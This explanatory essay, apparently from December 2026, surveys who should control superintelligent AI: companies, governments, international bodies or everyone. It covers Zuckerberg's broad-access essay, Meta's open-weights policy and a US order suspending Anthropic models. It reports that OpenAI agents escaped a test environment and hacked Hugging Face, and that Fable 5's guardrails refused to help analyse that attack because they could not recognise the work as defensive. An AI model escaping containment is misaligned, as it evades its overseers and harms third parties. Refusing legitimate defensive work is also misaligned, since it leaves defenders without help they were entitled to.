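# Who should control superintelligent AI: companies, governments or everyone

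## What it means to control a superintelligent system

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including science, engineering, persuasion and military planning. No company claims to have built it, but several are trying. Whoever directed such a system would have a large advantage, so people disagree about whether the companies that build it, governments, an international body or everyone should control it. Some argue that nobody should build it yet.

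Definitions of superintelligence vary slightly. The Washington Times (2025) described it as theoretical AI that far surpasses humans in every cognitive domain. According to *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026), an OpenAI policy report of April 2026 defined it as AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they have AI to help them. OpenAI's definition is more directly relevant to control, because people with their own AI could still resist a system that did not meet it.

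The heads of the leading AI companies think superintelligence is close. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that early versions might be only a couple of years away (Fortune, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August that people would be using it "in the next few years". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his June 2026 essay *Policy on AI Exponential*, he called it likely if AI keeps improving with added computing power for another year or two, as it has for a decade. These men raise money on such forecasts, which is a reason to discount the forecasts somewhat.

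METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This process, in which each generation of AI helps to build a stronger one, is called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, an AI system would design its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that it had not reached that point but might do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

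### The layers of control

"Control" can mean at least five things, and one party rarely has them all.

- Holding the weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model, copy it, or retrain it to drop its restrictions.
- Owning the compute, which is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. A party with the weights of a very large model and no data center can do little with them.
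- Deciding who may use the system, and for what.
- Choosing the values that go into it during training: what the model refuses, whose instructions it puts first, how it handles contested questions. This is part of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue. People who agree on that definition still disagree about whose goals those should be.
- Making the law that binds everyone who does any of the above.

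An episode from June 2026 shows how these forms of control can be split between different parties. Anthropic had just launched a new frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. At that point Anthropic held the weights, had chosen the model's values and decided who got which version. It had less control over the compute. Customers could also reach Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as GovCon Wire noted. Further back in the supply chain, Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market for AI chips and Taiwan's TSMC dominates their manufacture, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of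 AI* (Goldstein, 2026).

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It also asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for "all users in all regions", Amazon confirmed (*Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, The Express Tribune). Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, Axios, 2026). DW reported that, as conditions, Anthropic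 had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

For almost three weeks, a private company held the weights while a government department decided who could use the model. The department didn't need access to the model, but it did need a legal basis. It chose export control law, which normally governs transfers of sensitive technology, and applied it to the mere use of a model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as unprecedented. Anthropic obeyed but disputed the grounds. It said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The customers held none of the five layers and lost access without warning.

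All of this assumes that the AI does what somebody tells it to. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, asks who would rule Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", the company that owns the data center or the AI itself. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, raised a similar worry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), writing that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, a company or a state could hold every layer on the list without controlling the AI.

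### Forms of access, and which ones a developer can take back

The narrowest form of access is internal use, where the developer runs the model on its own computers and outsiders may not know it exists. A somewhat wider form is access for selected partners. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, in this way in April 2026 because the model was skilled at finding software flaws.

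A public service with safeguards gives still wider access. Anyone can send requests, usually for a fee, but the model stays on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the developer can monitor and filter requests and responses. A model that outsiders can reach only through the developer's service is called a closed model. For Fable 5, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The same happens with suspected distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Anthropic said that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks.

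Control is shared most widely when a model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download its weights. Many people call this open source, although strictly that term also covers the code and other parts of the system. Users can run the model privately, adapt it, and remove its safeguards. They still need compute, and the largest models require powerful hardware.

A developer can end internal use, partner access or a public service within hours, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have copied, whether or not the developer meant to publish them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to academic researchers and others case by case, to prevent misuse. Somebody leaked them a week later, and they have been available online ever since (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the Commerce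 Department could have forbidden American companies to host it, but it could not have deleted the copies abroad.

Ending a service does not undo everything either. Users keep what the model has made for them, and a rival that has trained its own model to imitate it keeps that model. Other people can also reproduce techniques that a company withholds. Seger and colleagues describe how Google Research held back the code for a method of imitating artistic styles because of concerns about misuse, but one person reproduced it in 11 days and published the result. How much this matters depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. If it favours defenders, an irreversible release may do little harm.

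### Four senses of "democratising AI"

Advocates of wide access often talk of democratising AI, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Seger and colleagues distinguished four meanings. Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use. Democratising development means letting more people help to build it, as when over 1,000 volunteers around the world spent a year on BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits means sharing the money from AI more widely. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would bind a company to give away part of its profits once they passed a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means giving the people AI affects a say in decisions about it, for instance through legislation or citizens' assemblies chosen by lot.

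Public control of AI can conflict with broad access to it. A public with a real say might vote to restrict access, as democracies do with some medicines. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people would benefit from using it themselves, but someone could easily use it to find new toxins. A licensed laboratory could run it, and everyone could still get the medicines. They conclude that democratizing governance takes precedence over democratizing use, development and profits, because those three are good only insofar as the people affected want them. They also suggest that people who just mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" instead of "democratization".

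Someone who regards access to AI as an individual right, closer to free speech than to a prescription drug, will not accept that a majority may vote it away. Zuckerberg leans toward this view. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* observed that he does not use the phrase "democratize AI", perhaps because it would imply a freedom to develop the technology as well as to use it.

The distinction is still useful because the four senses affect different layers of control. Wider use changes who has access, but not who controls the weights, the values or the law. Wider development requires weights and compute. Sharing profits need not change any layer of control. Only governance affects the values and the law, and it is the least developed of the four. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but admitted that it did not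 yet know how to arrange this. A year later, *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) described what it called initial steps, including Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which both tried to involve the public in a company's decisions. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that papers using the word mostly meant something narrower, easier access and use, and that 75% of them stated no goal for it.

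### Who holds what in December 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the weights of the frontier models, and Meta is trying to catch up. Amodei said in November that the US developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than a year ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI. When gaps are this small, competition rewards developers for moving faster and taking less care.

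The public can use models close to the frontier through services, but the companies decide how close. Anthropic said in June that it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and Meta plans to offer free versions of its models to billions. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches, pointed out that Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9 while holding back some newer models from general release until its misuse classifiers improve. Governments also influence these decisions. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in June after a government request.

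Among the large American developers, Meta has argued hardest for open weights. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports that in August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer and promised a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not taken the same approach. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have also published the weights of many models. Barak thinks the United States leads at the frontier but is falling behind on open weights.

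The present arrangement therefore lies somewhere between two poles. Under broad access, nearly everyone can use AI close to the strongest, through a service or through open weights. Under exclusive control, one or a few companies or governments alone decide who may use the strongest AI and for what. Five positions compete over where to go from here:

- Access for everyone: superintelligence should be in nearly everyone's hands, because safety comes from a balance of power, a state in which no actor is strong enough to override all the others.
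- Company control under law: the developers should keep the weights and run the services, while governments set safety tests and can block a dangerous release.
- Government control: a technology this powerful belongs under the authority of a state, which should decide who may use the strongest systems and might build or own them itself.
- Shared international control: countries should supervise or hold superintelligence jointly, perhaps through a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the comparison Altman drew in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026).
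- No superintelligence yet: nobody should build it, whoever would end up in charge, until there is good reason to think that people could keep control of it.

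## Zuckerberg's argument for giving superintelligence to everyone

The best-known case for broad access is *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay by Mark Zuckerberg that Meta published on August 10, 2026. He spends much of its 6,500 words on what people might do with a personal AI agent, from planning a child's baking to finding new drugs. The argument about control is shorter, and he doesn't set it out in steps. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

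1. People's values and interests conflict, and no technical advance will reconcile them. A single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', so it couldn't be benevolent to everyone.
2. If a few individuals, companies or governments held superintelligence, or if the AI itself held the power, the results would be worse for everyone else.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another in markets, courts and politics, as long as none of them is too strong for the rest.
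4. Therefore the way to make superintelligence safe is to distribute it so widely that nobody can dominate, with the balance tilted toward individuals.

Premise 1 is aimed at people who hope that researchers, given enough time, could perfect one benevolent system. No system could satisfy everybody, but people who lost some of the disputes might still find a single system tolerable. Constitutions also put some values ahead of others, and people who disagree about a great deal live under them. A world with billions of agents would also have to settle the same conflicts somehow. Meta plans to offer a free version and auction extra compute to people who want more, so ability to pay would settle some of those conflicts.

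Premise 2 is harder to dispute, because few of Zuckerberg's critics would disagree with his remark that trusting an absolute power to provide for humanity has not turned out well historically. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which he supports with an analogy to democratic institutions and three thought experiments. Each thought experiment compares a world where one party has superintelligence with a world where everyone does.

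In Zuckerberg's first example, only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and could win in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are now, because today one side often has more skill and money. In the second, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses, and all systems would be more secure than they are today. In the third, a single business with superintelligence would outcompete all others. If every business had it, the economy would be more dynamic and more people would share in the gains.

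The three examples rely on different mechanisms, so one could fail while the others held. In the legal example, the lawyers argue before a judge who is supposed to be neutral, and it matters whether one side can buy a better AI. The cybersecurity example depends on defenders repairing systems faster than attackers can break into them. The third depends on customers being able to go elsewhere.

Zuckerberg's argument also leaves out the options between one person having superintelligence and everyone having it. Almost nobody proposes that one person should have the only superintelligence. The serious alternatives are a few competing companies under safety laws, an elected government, or an international body. Showing that giving it to everyone is better than giving it to one person doesn't show that it is better than any of these. Zuckerberg does say that several frontier labs with different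 values would make the balance healthier, which suggests that he sees some value in the intermediate options too.

He also argues, in support of the third example, that compute will always be finite, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. If people can use AI to invent very valuable things, spending that compute on automating existing jobs will make less sense. He predicts more employment over time, but expects a much harder transition if the labs that focus on automating office work stay ahead.

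### Why he thinks secrecy is the most dangerous course

Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous scenario for keeping control over AI would be leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. A lab might do this in the name of safety, but he thinks it would lead toward a single superintelligence that no other system could check. He told Axios that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others talk about.

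This claim is about who can use a model, so a lab that rents a closed model to anyone is not keeping it for itself, even though it keeps the weights. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is a borderline case because only selected partners may use it.

A recent incident gives the claim some support. In July, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a start-up, according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026). The public had no access to the model involved, so keeping a model inside a lab doesn't make it harmless. Zuckerberg also points out that Hugging Face used widely available open models to repair its vulnerabilities.

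Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, draws nearly the opposite lesson. It argues that if developers can't reliably contain their agents even in tests, they shouldn't rush to improve them and give them to more people at once. Both lessons are compatible with the facts. The incident shows that internal models can be dangerous and that open models can help a victim, but it doesn't show that anyone would have been safer if OpenAI had released the attacking model first.

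### Alignment to the user

Zuckerberg complains that most labs use alignment to impose a central set of values. He says that one leading model refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. He writes that alignment at Meta will mean that an agent shares the goals and values of the person it works for, within "important legal and safety boundaries".

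This is partly a change of definition and partly a real disagreement. Every large developer wants its models to be useful to customers, and Zuckerberg accepts that some requests should be refused. Whoever decides which ones, whether Meta or a legislature, still puts some values into everyone's agent. He wants fewer of them, and few people would defend the school letter refusal. Requests that are useful to one person and dangerous to others are much harder to judge, and the new definition doesn't help with those.

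Much of Zuckerberg's argument depends on inferring alignment from widespread use. He reasons that people will not trust an agent with their private affairs if it acts against their interests. So if billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, developers must by then have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals' interests. He thinks this would be enough to establish the checks and balances that keep everyone safe.

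But wide adoption shows that people trust a product, and they can be wrong. Facebook is an awkward precedent. The Week's *Meta*, a round-up of reactions to the essay, includes Russell Brandom's comment in TechCrunch that Facebook's harmful effects are a central reason for public anxiety about AI. Daily use would also give people little warning of some failures. An agent might handle shopping and email faithfully for years and still behave badly in a rare situation with much higher stakes.

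The Platformer columnist objects more broadly that Zuckerberg turns AI safety into a question of who has power, when the first question is whether anyone can control these systems. This is a little unfair, because Zuckerberg does discuss control. He argues that many agents with different goals would restrain one another. But this assumes that the agents mostly do what their users want, which is the point in question.

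### His answer on self-improving AI

Zuckerberg himself raises one way the balance of power could collapse. If AI systems can improve themselves without human help, any lab that refuses to give its system substantial compute for this will fall behind the labs that do. Such a system might then make itself more efficient, and he thinks it could in theory get 100 or more times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of computing capacity. With a 100-fold gain, a system with 1% of the world's compute would have about as much intelligence as all the others combined, and one with 10% would have about eleven times as much.

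He considers two ways out. One is that several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time, and their systems might check one another. He has little confidence in this because it requires some of those systems to be benevolent, and he sees no clear reason to expect that of a superintelligence that people don't direct.

Zuckerberg's main answer is that people must direct "the significant majority of intelligence". Meta, other labs and cloud companies would build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to what individuals want. But by his own figures, most of the compute would not provide most of the intelligence unless efficiency gains also quickly reached ordinary users' agents.

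Zuckerberg also accepts that a self-improving AI would by definition pursue its own goals. He doesn't think this is inherently harmful, even if those goals differ from many people's, as long as people collectively remain more powerful. He says labs should watch such systems carefully and coordinate if they see signs of harmful behavior.

A month later he was less keen on coordination. Amodei had proposed that companies and countries jointly slow the development of advanced AI, and Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Zuckerberg replied that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, according to the Associated Press story *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026). He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, and had not asked anyone else to do the same. He repeated that labs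 should commit most of their compute to serving people. In October he told the Financial Times, in an interview republished by The Irish Times, that AI is a technology that companies can build responsibly "with normal guardrails". He rejected what he called the anthropomorphic vision, in which AI acts on its own.

Others at Meta seem more worried. Dawn Song, its vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who signed a statement in July. According to Platformer, they asked the US government to develop a framework for slowing AI development. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than humans in every field. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*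 reports that Wang endorsed Zuckerberg's rule about compute. But his worry is hard to reconcile with the August essay, because giving everyone a superintelligence would not give them power if they couldn't control it at all.

### What he concedes, and what is left of "everyone"

The title of the essay suggests equal shares. The detailed proposals in Meta's text are a good deal more qualified:

- Labs would give the government intermediate training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, along with engineers to help use them. Officials could then repair critical systems before the public got the finished model. Zuckerberg allows that the government might also need "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. He opposes a fixed review timetable, because a delay of even a month could cost the United States its lead, but accepts that labs could take more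 time when the lead is longer.
- Those who defend society against criminals and terrorists should always have more power and resources than the attackers. Usually this means more compute to run the same models, but sometimes it means better models.
- Biological and chemical risks call for extra humility, since there are few precedents. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, he notes, perhaps because there is little money in it. For now he would control physical materials more than knowledge, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change strategy if harmful cases began to appear.
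- The United States should keep its export controls on advanced chips, which slow foreign labs down. He would not stop Americans from using foreign open-weight models.
- Meta's independent board now has the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. He also acknowledges that he controls the company as its founder, which presumably limits how far the directors could defy him.

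The point about biology is the weakest of these. Waiting for harmful cases before acting works when the first ones do little damage. As the Platformer columnist points out, Zuckerberg doesn't explain how his approach would handle an irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic.

Two of the proposals are also in tension with other parts of the essay. Zuckerberg wants labs to help the police identify people who misuse AI, but he also promises a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see what a user's agent is doing. He doesn't say how Meta would identify them in that mode. He also wants the balance of power to favor individuals, but wants the government's defenders to stay stronger than anyone they might have to restrain. He recognizes that this second tension is old in liberal democracies, where citizens want both freedom and a state that can protect them. Democracies manage it through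 laws, courts and elections, which a company can't provide through an app.

With all this taken into account, Zuckerberg's position is less "give superintelligence to everyone equally" than "nobody should hold it exclusively". That still rules out quite a lot:

- a lab that reserves its best model for its own use
- a government project that shuts the public out
- one AI system that runs things for everybody's supposed good
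- a ban on open-weight models
- probably any licensing scheme that lets officials hold up releases as a matter of routine.

But Zuckerberg's proposal is compatible with closed models, higher prices for stronger models, a head start for the government, and a few companies owning nearly all the compute. In terms of the layers of control, everyone gets to use the technology and has a large say in the values of their own agent, while the companies keep the computers and the weights of any model they choose not to publish. The thought experiments require more than access, because two lawyers balance each other only if they are roughly equal. A client with last year's free model would be at a disadvantage against an opponent with this year's best one, even though both have access.

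### Meta's changing policy on open weights

Zuckerberg made an earlier version of the argument in July 2024, in a letter supporting open source that he wrote when Meta released a new generation of its Llama language models. He argued that open source would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and make the world safer. According to Time, he reasoned that governments and large institutions could use their own AI to police smaller actors who misused the technology, because they have more compute, provided that everyone has "access to similar generations of models". He also thought China would probably steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mainly deprive start-ups and universities of access.

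Critics disputed both points. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Time that attackers need to get lucky only once, while defenders need luck every time. Miotti also said that Zuckerberg's solution to theft was to hand over the technology for free. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied that not all large actors are benevolent, and that authoritarian states could use models like Llama for their own ends.

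Even in 2024, Zuckerberg said on a podcast that open release might become unsafe if capabilities changed significantly, as Nolan (2025) recalled in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*. He pulled back a year later, after Llama 4 had disappointed in April 2025 and while he was spending heavily on a new research team under Wang. On July 30 he published a letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, which introduced the idea of a superintelligence for each person and contrasted it with a future in which AI automates all valuable work and humanity lives "on a dole of its output". He still wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible, but wrote that Meta would now have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

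By 2025, Zuckerberg no longer treated open weights as the natural way to spread power. He had wanted people to have the model itself in 2024, but now he offered them a service that worked for them, and perhaps the model as well.

Zuckerberg's 2026 texts still focus on the service but restore some of the openness. On July 28 the Wall Street Journal ran his *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), which has the same main themes as the August essay. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reported that he saw broad access as the answer to cyberattacks, but wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment to address other dangers, such as biological ones. In the longer August essay he promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon". Meta published Muse Glimmer the same day. According to The Philadelphia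 Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, it is small enough to run on a personal computer.

A bigger test came on October 12, when Meta launched two closed models, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, which Wang described as "true frontier models". Prices range from 20 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to $200 a month for the stronger version. The Irish Times described the launch as a move away from Meta's emphasis on open source. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta would not say whether it would ever publish the models' weights. Wang insisted, however, that the company was "still committed to open source".

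Three days later Meta published the weights of a large model, about nine weeks after promising to. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, of which 42 billion are active at any one time. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the model Zuckerberg promised in August.

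People can run the model at home, but they need two high-end Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. Businesses can also rent it from several cloud providers. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* noted that open-weight models can take a lot of computing power and technical skill to operate at scale. Many developers, but not all, can use the model for free under a license with what Meta calls limited commercial terms. Meta says the model met the release thresholds in the company's own safety framework. It also gave the model extra safety training, but this protects people only if users don't remove it.

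Meta has also continued its scientific releases. It released UMA Nitro at a summit on open-source AI in the autumn, according to its *Advancing Science Together* (2026). UMA Nitro is a faster version of a model that simulates atoms and helps chemists look for medicines and materials.

None of this breaks the August promise, which was to release "some" models. But Meta's products no longer meet the condition that Zuckerberg set in 2024. The public can download Muse Spark but not the newer and stronger Muse Wonder. The essay also criticizes other labs for building AI for companies and governments, yet two months after it appeared, Meta was selling the best versions of its new model directly to businesses. Zuckerberg would answer that Meta still cares more about individuals than its rivals do, and his plan to offer free versions to billions of people gives that claim some support.

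### Does the essay just serve Meta's interests?

Many commentators thought the essay's argument served Meta's interests. The Platformer columnist linked its policy proposals to Meta's business. Faster approval of data centers would help Meta sell computing services. Export controls on chips would hold back the Chinese developers whose open-weight models compete with Meta's. Looser rules on training data would help Meta in lawsuits by writers and artists. Legal protection for distillation would let Meta train its models on the work of labs that are ahead of it. The columnist also found it odd that Zuckerberg celebrates ordinary people's power while Meta funds political committees that oppose state AI laws. Meta planned to spend $65 million on those committees in 2026. Zuckerberg holds up Meta's data center in Louisiana as a model of cooperation with local communities, but there were no public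 meetings about it before officials announced the deal.

*Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”* makes a more general version of the charge. It says that companies that lead a technology market keep their technology proprietary, while companies that are behind always argue for open standards because openness erodes the leaders' advantage. In August, Dave Lee of Bloomberg applied this to Meta in a column that The Week excerpted. He argued that Meta lacked a powerful closed model only because it had failed to build a competitive one.

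Events since then fit this theory fairly well. Meta published its best weights when it was behind, became more cautious when it hoped to catch up, and closed its best model when it thought it had caught up. The theory doesn't explain everything, since a company that cared only about its position might not have published Muse Spark three days after launching Muse Wonder. Still, giving away an older model costs Meta less than it would cost a company that makes its money by selling access. Zuckerberg himself said in 2024, in a remark that Nolan quoted, that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would for closed providers.

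The charge is a good reason not to rely on Meta's commitments. A plan for a safe future that requires Meta to keep publishing strong models, or to keep most of its compute for users, should rest on something firmer than an essay. The charge is also a reason to check which of the policies follow from the argument. Protecting distillation follows, since it spreads capability from the leaders to others. Export controls on chips don't obviously follow, because they keep compute away from a large part of the "everyone" in the title. Zuckerberg defends them separately, arguing that democratic countries should lead.

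Zuckerberg's financial interest is weak evidence that his argument is wrong. He may still have good reasons for his conclusion, and readers can examine each premise without knowing who wrote it. His rivals also have financial interests. In 2024 he suggested that closed developers warn about open models because they make their money by selling access, and that suspicion is about as reasonable as the one against him. Some of his proposals would also require Meta to give something up, including lending engineers to the government and offering a private mode that denies the company access to users' conversations.

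Some people with no apparent stake in Meta's success agree with parts of the essay. Adam Thierer, writing in National Review, welcomed it as a response to pessimism about AI and argued that not every AI system is dangerous enough to keep from the public. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future is no admirer of Zuckerberg but agreed with him about open source, arguing that people need shared access to AI to protect systems such as voting and benefits from hackers.

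Lane's next point may be the most damaging, because Zuckerberg's own theory supports it. Lane told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI it had designed, even if that AI were fully open source. Lane wanted as much competition as possible instead. Zuckerberg's second premise is that when a few hold great power, everyone else fares worse. A company whose agents managed the health, money and work of billions of people would hold that kind of power, even if each agent served its user faithfully.

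## Other arguments for broad access

Many people with no reason to defend Meta also advocate broad access, some on quite different grounds from Zuckerberg's. They disagree about what people should have access to. An argument for letting everyone rent an AI service may not justify publishing a model's weights, and a good argument for publishing weights today may fail if AI becomes much more dangerous.

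### Barak on emergencies and liberty

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, accepts that the risks are real. In his July essay on Windows on Theory, he worries about what people do in the name of such risks. There were many Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. Barak thinks, in hindsight, that neither threat justified the freedoms Americans lost. He expects that an attempt to make AI perfectly safe would fail and that people would lose their liberty in the process.

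Barak also opposes a temporary monopoly, in which a careful lab or a government takes control now and shares it once the danger has passed. He compares this to bloody revolutions, which often lead to authoritarian regimes, and doubts that anyone can reach a decentralized future by centralized means. He credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances, since not all of its presidents were saints or geniuses. So he wants nobody to have a monopoly on intelligence, not even an AI with good character.

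Barak concedes that the technical trend works against broad access. The hobbyists of the 1970s wanted small, cheap computers in place of IBM's mainframes, and they got them. AI is moving toward larger systems, because models improve with more compute, data and power. He thinks concentrated power could be the "default path" unless people and legislators choose otherwise.

The historical argument is weak in its choice of cases. McCarthyism looks bad partly because the country could survive a number of spies. Governments have also restricted access to plutonium for decades, and few people regret it. If superintelligence could help a small group start a pandemic, plutonium might be the better comparison. Barak answers that we should be empirical about both the risks and the safeguards. That seems right, but it means his conclusion could change with the evidence.

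Barak has since proposed that people stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Barak thinks the world will fail at this on its current path. Mowshowitz adds that the plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement one. Somebody would have to enforce such a cap on every developer, so some centralization may be hard to avoid.

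### The open-weights letter

On July 24, 2026, a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the US government to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat leading American models on some benchmarks. PPC Land summarized reports that the Commerce Department had considered a trade blacklist for several Chinese labs, and that the White House had considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared that these plans would hurt innovation had stopped them, but the balance inside the administration was shifting against those officials.

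The letter had 25 signatories at launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, according to Fortune (2026). By August 3 there were more than 270, including Google, Meta, Amazon, SpaceX, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Apple is also not on the list.

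Much of the letter is about the business benefits of open weights. A hospital or a start-up can adapt a strong model without training one from scratch, keep its data on its own machines, and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories' safety argument bears more directly on who should control AI. They argue that closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. When the weights are public, many researchers can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. The signatories concede that developers can't control published weights or easily trace modified copies.

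Events that summer, beginning with the shutdown of Fable 5, supported the argument about single points of failure. When OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with Fable 5, but the model's guardrails couldn't identify the work as defensive. Hugging Face then contained the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

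A customer can guard against one company's failure by keeping an account with another, but that doesn't help if the same government restricts both. In June, the US government also got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A model running on the customer's own computers would have kept working.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker. A programmer can read the code and find the faulty line, but nobody can read hundreds of billions of learned numbers and tell what a model will do. Researchers can still run experiments on open weights that a closed service doesn't allow. The larger difference is that people who want to misuse a model won't install a fix. The owner of a web server wants the repair, but a person who wants a model's help with a weapon will keep the old copy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a similar reason for not signing. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he doubted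 that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

Many people could also examine a model without everyone having it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) objects to a handful of companies deciding who can work at the frontier, but he doesn't support openness regardless of the risks, which he takes seriously. He wants a research commons with the resources to compete.

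Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses the closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Signing was also easy for OpenAI and Google, because it didn't commit them to publish anything. The text doesn't mention superintelligence, and the signatories recommend keeping frontier models for the hardest problems and using cheaper ones elsewhere, which is compatible with a permanent gap between open models and the best closed ones.

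### Buterin's defensive acceleration

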